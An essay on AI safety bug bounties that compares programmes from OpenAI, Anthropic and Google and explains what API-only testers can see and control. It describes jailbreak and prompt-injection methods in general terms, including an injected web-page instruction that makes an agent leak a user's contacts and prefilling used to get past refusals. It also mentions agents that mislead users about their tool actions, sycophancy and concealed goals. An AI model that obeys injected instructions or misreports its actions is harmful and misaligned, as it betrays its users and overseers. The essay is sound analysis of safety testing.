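# Do public bounties through API access help or hinder outside testers of AI safety?

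## What it means to hunt safety problems through an API

A safety bounty is a payment that an AI developer offers to people outside the company for reports of harmful or unintended behaviour in its systems. It grew out of the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws in software, but it covers a different kind of fault. For example, a chatbot may explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen even though the servers it runs on are secure. Most people who take up these offers never have a copy of the model. They reach it only through an application programming interface (API), the channel customers use to send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs.

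Paying outsiders to find safety flaws in AI models is a recent practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began testing such payments in August 2024. Axios reported then, in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. An API lets a developer have many strangers test a model without handing it over, but it also hides much of what an engineer would want to examine.

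### The parts of a deployed system

An API gives testers access to a deployed system, of which the model is one component. A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one. The developer usually trains the model to refuse certain requests before releasing it. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, also places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions about the model's role and limits. Separate models called safeguard classifiers screen inputs and outputs and block any they classify as harmful. Many products also connect the model to tools so that it can search the web, run code or send messages. A model that works through such steps on its own is called an agent. Monitoring covers the whole system through logs, automated flags and human reviewers, who look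 for patterns across an account and may suspend it well after the conversation has ended.

Suppose a user asks how to culture a dangerous microbe and gets no useful answer. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse because of its training or the system prompt. A classifier may also have blocked the question or the answer. These cases can look alike from outside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who can only send queries cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. So if a single output filter is the only thing blocking the answer, a tester who receives a refusal has little way of finding that out.

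Developers sometimes challenge testers to break the whole system, not just the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a single prompt that gets answers to all five biological safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A prompt that overcomes the model's training but triggers a filter doesn't qualify. With agents, the fault may lie in how the parts work together. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. The model, the web tool and the email account may each be working as intended.

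### One report, from first query to repair

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes how testers can look for universal jailbreaks, which are single input methods that make a model answer a wide range of prohibited questions. A freelance security researcher, for example, would apply to Anthropic, receive an invitation through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes for other firms, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. She would then get free use of a model alias (a name that leads to the same model and classifiers as the live product) and a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer.

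She first asks one of those questions plainly and gets a refusal. Anthropic runs the servers and can see her text, the classifiers' results, the output, and everything else her account has sent. One stated purpose of the programme is to test whether the company's monitoring detects such attempts, so even her failures are useful to Anthropic. She can't see the classifiers' results or the monitoring, so she doesn't learn whether her fortieth attempt came closer than her fourth unless the output gives a hint.

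Some weeks later she has a method that works on most of the questions, and she writes it up with the inputs and the replies. The developer needs specific details from her. For *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the reporter's location, since one name such as Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products. On most of the forms, reporters are asked only for the model's name. Anthropic's alias provides part of this information in advance, because both sides know which configuration the tester used.

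HackerOne passes the report to Anthropic, which runs the model. Anthropic's staff triage reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate, out of scope and urgent. They can rerun the tester's method and grade the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric. The grade determines the payment, on a sliding scale of up to $35,000. The tester does not see the rubric. She also cannot check whether her jailbreak is novel, the other condition for payment, because only Anthropic knows what its own staff and other testers had already found.

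The tester's work ends when she is paid, but the developer still has to fix the problem by retraining a classifier, training the model further or changing what the monitoring looks for. From outside, the tester may notice only that her method has stopped working. Another developer whose model has the same weakness will probably not hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish testers' reports or share them with competitors.

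### What bounties did for software

Netscape, an early browser company, started the bug bounty in 1995. For example, a hunter might find that a certain file crashes a browser. An engineer at the browser company opens the same file in the same version and gets the same crash. The team that maintains the faulty component changes the code, and the next update stops the crash for everyone who installs it. The company and the hunter may still disagree about how serious the bug was, but they seldom disagree about whether it existed or has been fixed.

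*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two browsers. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Reports from the programmes accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Both programmes were cost-effective compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Most paid hunters earned only one reward, and few could have lived on what they earned.

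A company cannot tell from the share of bugs it patched how many it would have missed without the bounty. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied this question with a much larger record in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, with 12,221 from outsiders and 13,137 from inside Google. They argue that a report's value depends on the chance that an attacker would have exploited the flaw before some other well-meaning person reported it. A report therefore adds little if staff were about to find the flaw anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. In the second case, the patch might even draw attention to the flaw. They could identify only 37 Chromium vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the wild, which is a reason not to judge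 a bounty by its number of reports.

Two of their findings do favour outsiders. External and internal reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the component and the severity, so the hunters were not simply repeating the staff's work. And only 8.63% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable releases were reported again by someone else. That figure is low partly because patching a bug prevents others from finding it, but it is also consistent with many bugs being found only when a particular person happens to look in the right place.

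The browser record applies only partly to AI. The code for Chromium and Firefox is public, so people hunting for browser bugs can read the program, alter it and run it at home. Their record therefore supports paying a crowd, but it provides almost no evidence about a crowd that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

### Why a language model fits the pattern badly

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, it excluded model safety issues. Its rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme, described these issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). This objection has merit at each step that went smoothly in the browser example.

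Safety problems found through an API can be hard to reproduce. The software draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. Someone therefore has to decide how often a failure must occur to count. If a method works one time in twenty and an engineer tests it with ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, and the engineer may well close a true report as invalid. OpenAI (2026) deals with this in its safety bounty by requiring that a prompt injection work at least half the time. The rule makes triage quick but excludes rarer failures, which could still do a good deal of harm in a product with many millions of users.

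It is also less clear who is responsible for a safety flaw than for an ordinary software bug. A prohibited answer comes from training on a vast quantity of text rather than from a line of code that some team maintains, and several companies' models may share the weakness. Whether the answer is a flaw can also be a matter of judgement. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and people can disagree about an implicit policy in a way that they cannot about a crash.

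Fixing the problem is the hardest part. A developer can block the exact wording in a report within hours, but a slightly different wording may still get through. Training the model further to block all similar inputs may make it refuse harmless questions. The developer also can't confirm the fix with a single test, as they could with a software bug by reopening the file that caused the crash.

Newer programmes partly overcome this misfit by narrowing the target until it resembles a bug. Anthropic uses a fixed set of questions, so triage staff can reproduce a reported result, and focuses on one classifier system, so it is clear who should fix a fault. OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular harms. It will consider other flaws case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. These limits are sensible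 administratively, but a diffuse problem, such as a tendency to flatter users or to mislead them in long conversations, may earn no reward even if it matters more than any problem the programmes cover.

### Degrees of access

Casper and colleagues classify testers' access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets a tester inspect and change the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result). They add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the findings of internal tests. It is separate because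 a tester could have every weight of a model and still not know what the developer's staff had already tried.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover information and time as well as access to the model. The paper discusses access in the context of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term.

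| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries; versions from different stages of training; a helpful-only model; the model's written reasoning; classifiers that the tester can switch on and off | System prompt; topics in and left out of the training data; list, design and performance of safeguards; summary statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
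| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds non-public tool configurations, sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

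A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. The boundaries between types of access are partly a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access.

A bounty hunter with only ordinary customer access to a public API falls below AL1, the lowest access level, because they have no helpful-only model and cannot turn off the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues write that when evaluators can test only the commercial product, its guardrails can hide the model's real capabilities, and query limits may leave too few results for a sound statistical conclusion. Even at AL1, they expect evaluators to find little beyond obvious vulnerabilities.

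Bounty hunters may have more time than other outside testers. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, whereas an accepted tester in Anthropic's standing programme can submit at any time, though the model and its classifiers may change in the meantime. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do needs the safeguards off, but a bounty hunter testing whether the safeguards hold needs them on. The live product is the right thing to test for that purpose, though it is awkward to learn from.

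### Three questions and two comparisons

Whether bounties through an API help or hinder is really several questions, and evidence on one can easily pass for evidence on another.

To find out whether API-only access hides problems, a researcher would give similar testers the same system with different degrees of access and compare what they find. Whether the testers are paid doesn't matter for this question.

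To test whether paying a crowd uncovers more safety problems, a study should keep access fixed while changing the number of testers, their variety or their reward. A thousand people make more attempts than ten, so a fair test also has to separate the benefit of different kinds of testers from the benefit of more attempts.

Outside testers often find it hard to tell whether a problem they report is new to the developer. A valid report may describe something that staff logged months earlier and either decided to accept or were already fixing. Atefi and colleagues could compare problems found by staff with those found by outsiders because Google and Mozilla keep issue trackers that researchers can read. Comparable records for AI systems mostly stay inside the company, so an outsider has to rely on the developer's statement or on indirect signs, such as a sudden change to the product after a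 report.

Whether a bounty helps also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with no outside testing, a bounty helps if it brings in even a few serious problems that the developer did not know about, without producing more reports than staff can sort. The standard is higher when the comparison is with deeper access, because the same money and staff time could have gone to a small group of evaluators with a helpful-only model and the classifiers' scores. A tester who spends six weeks finding one universal jailbreak through the API has helped by the first standard. But if she could have found it in two days with the classifiers' scores, and then found three more, the restriction has hindered her by the second. The fair standard depends on whether the developer would have granted deeper access if it had no bounty to offer instead, which outsiders rarely learn.

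## What current bounty programmes pay for, permit and keep secret

Bounty hunters are paid only if a developer accepts their reports, so they decide where to spend their time largely based on a programme's scope, exclusions and payouts, which they read before testing the product. These rules are therefore early evidence of which problems outsiders will look for and which they will probably ignore.

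Four programmes at three developers show the range of current bounties. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. In July, OpenAI turned its temporary biology bounty on GPT-5.5 into a standing private programme, the Bio Bounty, and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic runs a standing Model Safety Bug Bounty. Google launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists its scope and base rewards, and bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google had explained its terms on publication a year earlier, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

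| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | March 2026 | July 2026 | March 2026 | October 2025; publication terms from 2024 |
| Who may enter | The public, through Bugcrowd | Accepted applicants with a ChatGPT account | Accepted applicants, through HackerOne | The public |
| System in scope | Agents such as the Atlas browser and Codex, their links to other apps, and account controls | GPT-5.6 (also GPT-5.5 until 27 July) | The classifiers guarding Anthropic's most advanced model | AI features in Search, Gemini, Workspace and other products |
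| Excluded findings | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy without demonstrable harm | Anything except universal jailbreaks on a set biology challenge | Narrow jailbreaks; subjects other than biology; ordinary security flaws | Jailbreaks, prompt injections as such, alignment issues |
| Top reward | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Confidentiality | No non-disclosure agreement announced | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even resolved jailbreaks | Reasonable notice before publication |
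| Access supplied | None announced beyond the product | A place on the bounty platform | Free model alias with the live classifiers | None announced beyond the products |

Anthropic is the only one of the three to advertise free access to a model. It also runs occasional tests of classifiers it hopes to launch, so participants may find a fault before customers encounter it. But none of the published terms offers a helpful-only model, classifier scores or any other view of the system's internals, so the rewards encourage more testing with the same limited access.

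### Agents and accounts in the open programmes

OpenAI's public programme mostly covers agents. For example, a hunter might hide an instruction in a restaurant's web page that makes a ChatGPT agent booking a table there send her the user's contacts. She can claim a reward if the trick works at least half the time. OpenAI also pays when one of its agents performs a disallowed action on the company's own website at scale, or takes some other action that could plausibly do material harm. The remaining categories cover leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. These categories protect the company at least as much as its users, although an effective ban may also keep out a dangerous user.

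*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high, partly because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That example doesn't fit, since the threshold applies to hijacked agents and the public programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks, but the same worry applies to agent hijacks that rarely succeed. OpenAI's detailed rules on Bugcrowd, as the essay quotes them, are less strict than its announcement. They allow for partial or probabilistic exploits with a high impact if the bounty hunter can show that the result wasn't a fluke, which may take many queries when the failure is rare.

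Google's rewards depend on the harm to the victim and the product attacked. An attack that changes someone's account or data through a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, earns the top base reward of $20,000. The same attack through a standard product such as AI Studio earns up to $15,000. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but the forum essay's examples of what Google rewards include an injected instruction that makes an agent change an account or leak an email. Both accounts can be correct if Google pays for the resulting harm but not for the injection alone. A hunter who only gets the model to obey a hidden instruction would then need to show that it causes harm before earning a reward.

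Both companies also consider whether an answer adds anything to what people can find elsewhere. Google's (2023) first scope for AI products excluded harmful answers that were already online. OpenAI lists rude language and information that a search engine easily finds as examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for. This test keeps out many trivial reports, but it is harder to apply to dangerous technical knowledge, where each fact may be public and the answer helps by choosing and ordering the facts. A hunter would need expertise in the subject to argue that an answer helps in this way, and a transcript alone may not be enough to prove it.

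### Why developers leave jailbreaks out

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for refusing to pay for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so staff struggle to judge how much it harms users. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, and staff can't easily tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks count as the same one. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case nobody could fix them all.

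Google's staff also had trouble reproducing AI reports in general, even when the hunter supplied a clear written account and a screen recording. A model's replies are partly random, and the staff found that a fault may also disappear and reappear as the company adjusts the model.

OpenAI objected in 2023 that model safety issues are not discrete bugs, which is close to Google's third reason. It adds in its security bounty rules that such issues often need substantial research and a broader approach. People who find them are sent to a separate form that offers no reward.

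These reasons count more against an open-ended offer than against paying for jailbreaks at all, since a fixed set of questions and a known configuration remove much of the difficulty. Someone must still judge which submissions are duplicates. The supply of jailbreaks may still be endless, but a developer can learn something from how quickly they arrive. Anthropic says one purpose of its programme is to assess its safeguards continuously, and new jailbreaks are useful for that even if they never stop arriving.

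Google conceded in 2024 that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them in its bounty programme. It planned to give particular researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and spot duplicates. When it launched the new programme in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks and said that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content. Users can report those problems through each product's feedback function, but Google doesn't pay for the reports.

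### The closed programmes on biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic pay several times the top reward of OpenAI's public safety programme for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, the gravest harm their bounties cover. They choose who takes part and require participants to keep the work confidential. For the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026, OpenAI invited a vetted list of people with experience of testing models on biology, and also reviewed new applications. Applicants in July must give their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. Testers who are not selected may look only for the narrow set of harms covered by public programmes.

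Developers have good reasons to close these programmes to the public. The test questions ask for dangerous information, and a successful entry contains the answers. A public contest would also invite thousands of strangers to practise extracting help with biological weapons from a live product. But selecting on past experience excludes skilled people who have no track record. The forum essay suggests letting newcomers earn admission by trying out their ideas in a test environment without sensitive information and explaining their strategy as they go.

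Anthropic has raised its bounties while narrowing their scope. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the company offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cybersecurity. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 in a programme that ran for about a week and excluded cybersecurity. The current $35,000 bounty covers only biological threats. Paying more for a narrower target makes sense if the company has put its strongest classifiers there and wants to test them, but it also draws skilled testers away from the subjects it no longer covers.

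The prize rules also affect how testers behave. In April OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt cleared all five questions, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. Someone who came second with a different method had no guaranteed payment. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so the finder of a second method can still be paid. In July OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 on both models, and its announcement did not repeat the condition about being first.

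Anthropic's secrecy terms are unusually broad. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not reveal any jailbreaks (even resolved ones), the questions, classifier details, the models under test, other participants' names or any other information related to the programme. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the April round covered all prompts, model replies, findings and communications.

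Secrecy about a working universal jailbreak is easy to defend, since anyone who read about it could use it. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, although the same method may still work on another company's model. It is weakest for information that contains no method. If a skilled tester spends 200 hours on Anthropic's classifiers without breaking them, customers and regulators would like to know, but the final clause appears to stop her from publishing even that. Such secrecy also limits what other developers can learn and repair.

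By contrast, Google's open programme requires time to fix a fault before the hunter publishes, but otherwise leaves the decision to her. In Google's words, "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic is also more open when it reports flaws to others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* describes a policy of November 2026 on flaws that Claude models find in other companies' software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give those companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw before making it public, down from 90. One reason it gives is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. The policy doesn't apply to what outsiders report to Anthropic. The argument about rediscovery seems to apply to jailbreaks too, though the comparison is imperfect because a software patch usually closes a hole, while retraining a classifier may only narrow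 it.

### Problems that no programme pays for

Some of the problems that most worry safety researchers fall outside all four scopes. One is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, for example by praising a reckless plan to stop taking a medicine. Google excludes it as a problem of content or alignment, and the two biology programmes don't cover it. The case-by-case clause in OpenAI's public programme requires both direct harm and a discrete remedy. A tester might show direct harm with a bad enough conversation, but would have more trouble showing a discrete remedy, because developers deal with sycophancy by changing how they train a model, which affects everything else it does.

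Deception is a partial exception. According to the forum essay, OpenAI rewards reports of agents whose tool actions mislead the user. An agent that deletes a folder and then says it made a backup might qualify, because the action and the loss are both definite. A general tendency to mislead through slightly false accounts across many conversations would be much harder to submit. None of the four programmes rewards evidence that a model has concealed goals. A hunter with API access could at best collect suspicious episodes, and staff would have to decide whether those episodes had a common cause.

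The gaps also include some clear misuse. Under their standing terms, none of the four pays for a universal jailbreak that gets help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, unless it also works on the biology questions. OpenAI and Anthropic leave room for occasional private campaigns, so either may have paid for such findings without announcing it. Google also does not pay for false statements that a model makes up, and neither does OpenAI under its security programme.

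People who find such problems can still report them without pay. Under its security rules, OpenAI may also, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety submitted as a paper. A paper suits a diffuse problem better than a bug report does, because it can present hundreds of conversations and compare models. But OpenAI promises no particular sum, so the possible reward gives freelance hunters little reason to start work. These rules make a shortage of bounty reports about sycophancy or concealed goals likely, so the shortage is no evidence that the problems are rare.

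### What the programmes have paid

The forum essay counted six vulnerabilities that OpenAI had rewarded through its public safety programme, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. The minimum payout is also $250, so every reward in those months must have been that amount. OpenAI announced the programme's launch on 25 March 2026, but the essay says it started in July 2025. An earlier private trial on Bugcrowd would explain the difference, but the announcement doesn't mention one. The essay probably dates from between late April and early July 2026, because it gives the old reward of $25,000 for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Six rewards is therefore a slow start if counted over the one to three and a half months since the public launch, and a much weaker result if the programme had been running since July 2025.

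Quinn had found two rewards, averaging $500, within days of the safety programme's launch. OpenAI's security bounty began much faster. On its first day, more than 500 people signed up and hunters found 14 flaws, with an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Pringle (2023) in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that OpenAI had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities by the time the safety programme opened, which is nearly 12 a month over three years.

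The essay offers three explanations for the low count. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, which the writer finds most likely. Too few people may know about the programme or have tried it. Or OpenAI may interpret its rules strictly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected and why, so an outsider can't tell these explanations apart. For example, five payouts could come from five reports or from 500.

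The safety total may also understate what hunters found, because OpenAI's terms let staff move reports between the safety and security programmes, depending on which team owns the problem. For example, a reward for reporting a hijacked agent that exposes private data could be counted under security. The exclusions matter too, because the public programme rejects jailbreaks, which many people already attempt for fun.

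The size of rewards may also be part of the answer, and the gap with security rewards has grown since the launch. OpenAI had already raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). In November 2026 it raised the rest of the scale. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) found that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

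The figure of $172,000 comes from multiplying bonuses together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for a hunter in the top loyalty tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI presented this sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. Clubic's other example, closer to ordinary work, is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Finding one used to earn $6,500 and could now earn $51,577 (the $30,000 base plus the same three bonuses). That is nearly seven times the safety programme's top reward at launch. A hunter who can do both kinds of work has a strong financial incentive to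 look for the account flaw, even if a badly behaved agent would hurt more people.

The format of a bounty programme can greatly affect how much it pays per report. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000, or roughly $360 per report. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. In April 2025, Google held an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo on its AI products, which brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By October 2025, Google had paid a little over $430,000 in total for reports on AI products. If it counted all these awards in the same way, the Tokyo event accounted for most of that total.

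The invited hunters may have been more skilled, the event may have paid more generously, or a few days of concentrated work may have suited the task. The totals can't separate these causes. They also mainly cover security and abuse flaws, since Google was already refusing to pay for jailbreaks. But they make it risky to use an open programme's results alone to judge what outsiders can find.

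## What an API shows a tester and what it hides

A bounty hunter can use only the controls an API offers and see only the information it returns. Developers often change both when they release a new model. Anthropic has removed several controls from recent Claude models, including prefilling, so a test that was easy on an older model may be impossible on its successor. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's most capable models in November 2026, illustrates which controls remain.

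### Instructions and conversations

Anthropic's API lets a tester write her own system prompt. She can imitate a business that builds on the model, such as a pharmacy, and test whether the business's instructions weaken the model's refusals. She learns less about a finished chat app this way. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an app's interface can hide extra layers such as content filters.

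By default, a tester sends the whole conversation with every request. According to Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*, a request can hold up to 100,000 messages, and the tester can write the model's side of the conversation as well as her own. If a model gives dangerous advice after thirty friendly messages, the tester can remove the tenth, run the conversation again and see whether the advice changes.

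This kind of comparison is harder on Fable 5.2. The model reasons before it answers, and the API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the tester sends back with her next message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API rejects a request if she has edited an earlier message but still includes the reasoning that followed it. She can remove those blocks, but then the model continues without its earlier reasoning. For a fair comparison, she would have to remove them from the unedited conversation too, and then neither version would match what an ordinary user gets.

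### Sampling, prefilling and raw completion

Sampling settings control how random the output is. The best known is temperature, which divides the model's scores for possible next words before the software turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature, the probability of that word is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model had only two possible opening words, it might start a refusal 90% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. The harmful answer would then fall to about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to 25% at a temperature of 2. A tester can use a low temperature to make a common result easy to reproduce and a high one to bring out rare answers. Anthropic now tells customers to leave out temperature and two related settings on Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests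 to many developers' models, says these settings were removed starting with Claude Opus 4.7. Without them, a tester who wants to see rare answers has to repeat her request many times.

Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A model may refuse a dangerous request when it starts the reply itself but answer when the tester supplies a compliant opening, which would show her that the refusal depends heavily on the first few words. Anthropic once recommended prefilling to customers as a "powerful technique" for controlling format and skipping introductions.

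Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to its *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't cite safety as a reason, although its list of common uses includes steering around unnecessary refusals. Older models still accept prefilling, but Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that, Claude Haiku 4.5 will be the only model on its current list that accepts prefilling.

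A tester can still write complete earlier replies for the model and see whether it continues in the same way. Anthropic also allows a narrow exception to the ban when a safeguard stops a reply partway. The customer may then ask a substitute model to continue from the text already produced. The tester can't choose that text, so the exception is of little use for probing refusals.

Raw text completion has no chat format. The tester supplies any text, such as half a news article, and the model continues it. OpenAI's first public API, in 2020, worked this way. Raw completion helps a tester tell whether a model picked something up from its original training text or learned it later as an assistant. The interface described in Anthropic's reference accepts only a structured list of messages, so a tester using it always tests the model in its role as an assistant.

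### Probabilities, reasoning and refusal labels

Some APIs return log-probabilities for the most likely next words, which show how close a model came to giving a different answer. For example, a tester's first prompt might give a compliant opening a probability of one in 100,000, and her tenth prompt one in 500. Both prompts would almost always produce a refusal, but she could see from the probabilities that she was making progress. Anthropic lists no setting that returns log-probabilities.

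Charnock and colleagues write that seeing a model's reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability, and may also expose dangerous patterns of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's API never returns the raw reasoning. A tester can get a summary, though on recent models she has to request it. A different model writes the summary, so if it contains nothing suspicious, she can't tell whether the reasoning didn't either or the summariser left something out. On Fable 5.2 and several other models, the API may also refuse a request to include the reasoning in the answer.

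According to Anthropic, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, the API response includes a refusal label and a category. A tester can use the label to distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal the model wrote, but the API doesn't show the classifier's score.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google both returned summaries of their models' reasoning through their APIs, and both offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning for some of their models. The models they sell in late 2026 may not support log-probabilities or fine-tuning, because developers can drop a feature with each new release, as Anthropic did with prefilling.

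### Fine-tuning and fixed versions

Fine-tuning lets a tester see whether a little extra training removes a model's refusals or brings out an ability that ordinary questions missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists custom fine-tuning, helpful-only models and special test channels as access that a more comprehensive assessment needs beyond a standard API.

A fixed model version lets a second tester check the first one's result. Anthropic's 4.5 models have dated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, while newer ones have undated names, such as claude-fable-5-2. When Anthropic retires a model, outsiders can no longer rerun old tests on it. If a bounty hunter reported a flaw in Sonnet 4.5 in October 2026, other customers would have until the end of November to reproduce it.

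Testers who run a model on their own machines avoid this problem because, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, they can keep the same version for as long as they like. This works only for models whose developers publish the weights, and it can be expensive. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers.

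### When the system changes during a test

Brundage and colleagues list practical obstacles to evaluating models through APIs. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, may be "crushingly low". Some API faults appear only after a test has run for hours, and requests to very large, slow models can time out. Anthropic also has ramp limits, which cap how fast an account's usage can grow. These could delay a tester who has tried a method twenty times and now wants to run it ten thousand times.

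Changes to the model can do more damage, because a tester may not notice them. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or add new reasoning settings without warning. When their servers are overloaded, some switch to a weaker model without telling users. Others use a quantised version, with weights stored less precisely to save computing power. If a prompt injection works in 5 of 100 attempts in the morning and 15 of 100 in the afternoon, the tester may have improved her method, or the developer may have switched models. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on their own experience, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, so their list is good evidence that these problems occur, but it doesn't show how often.

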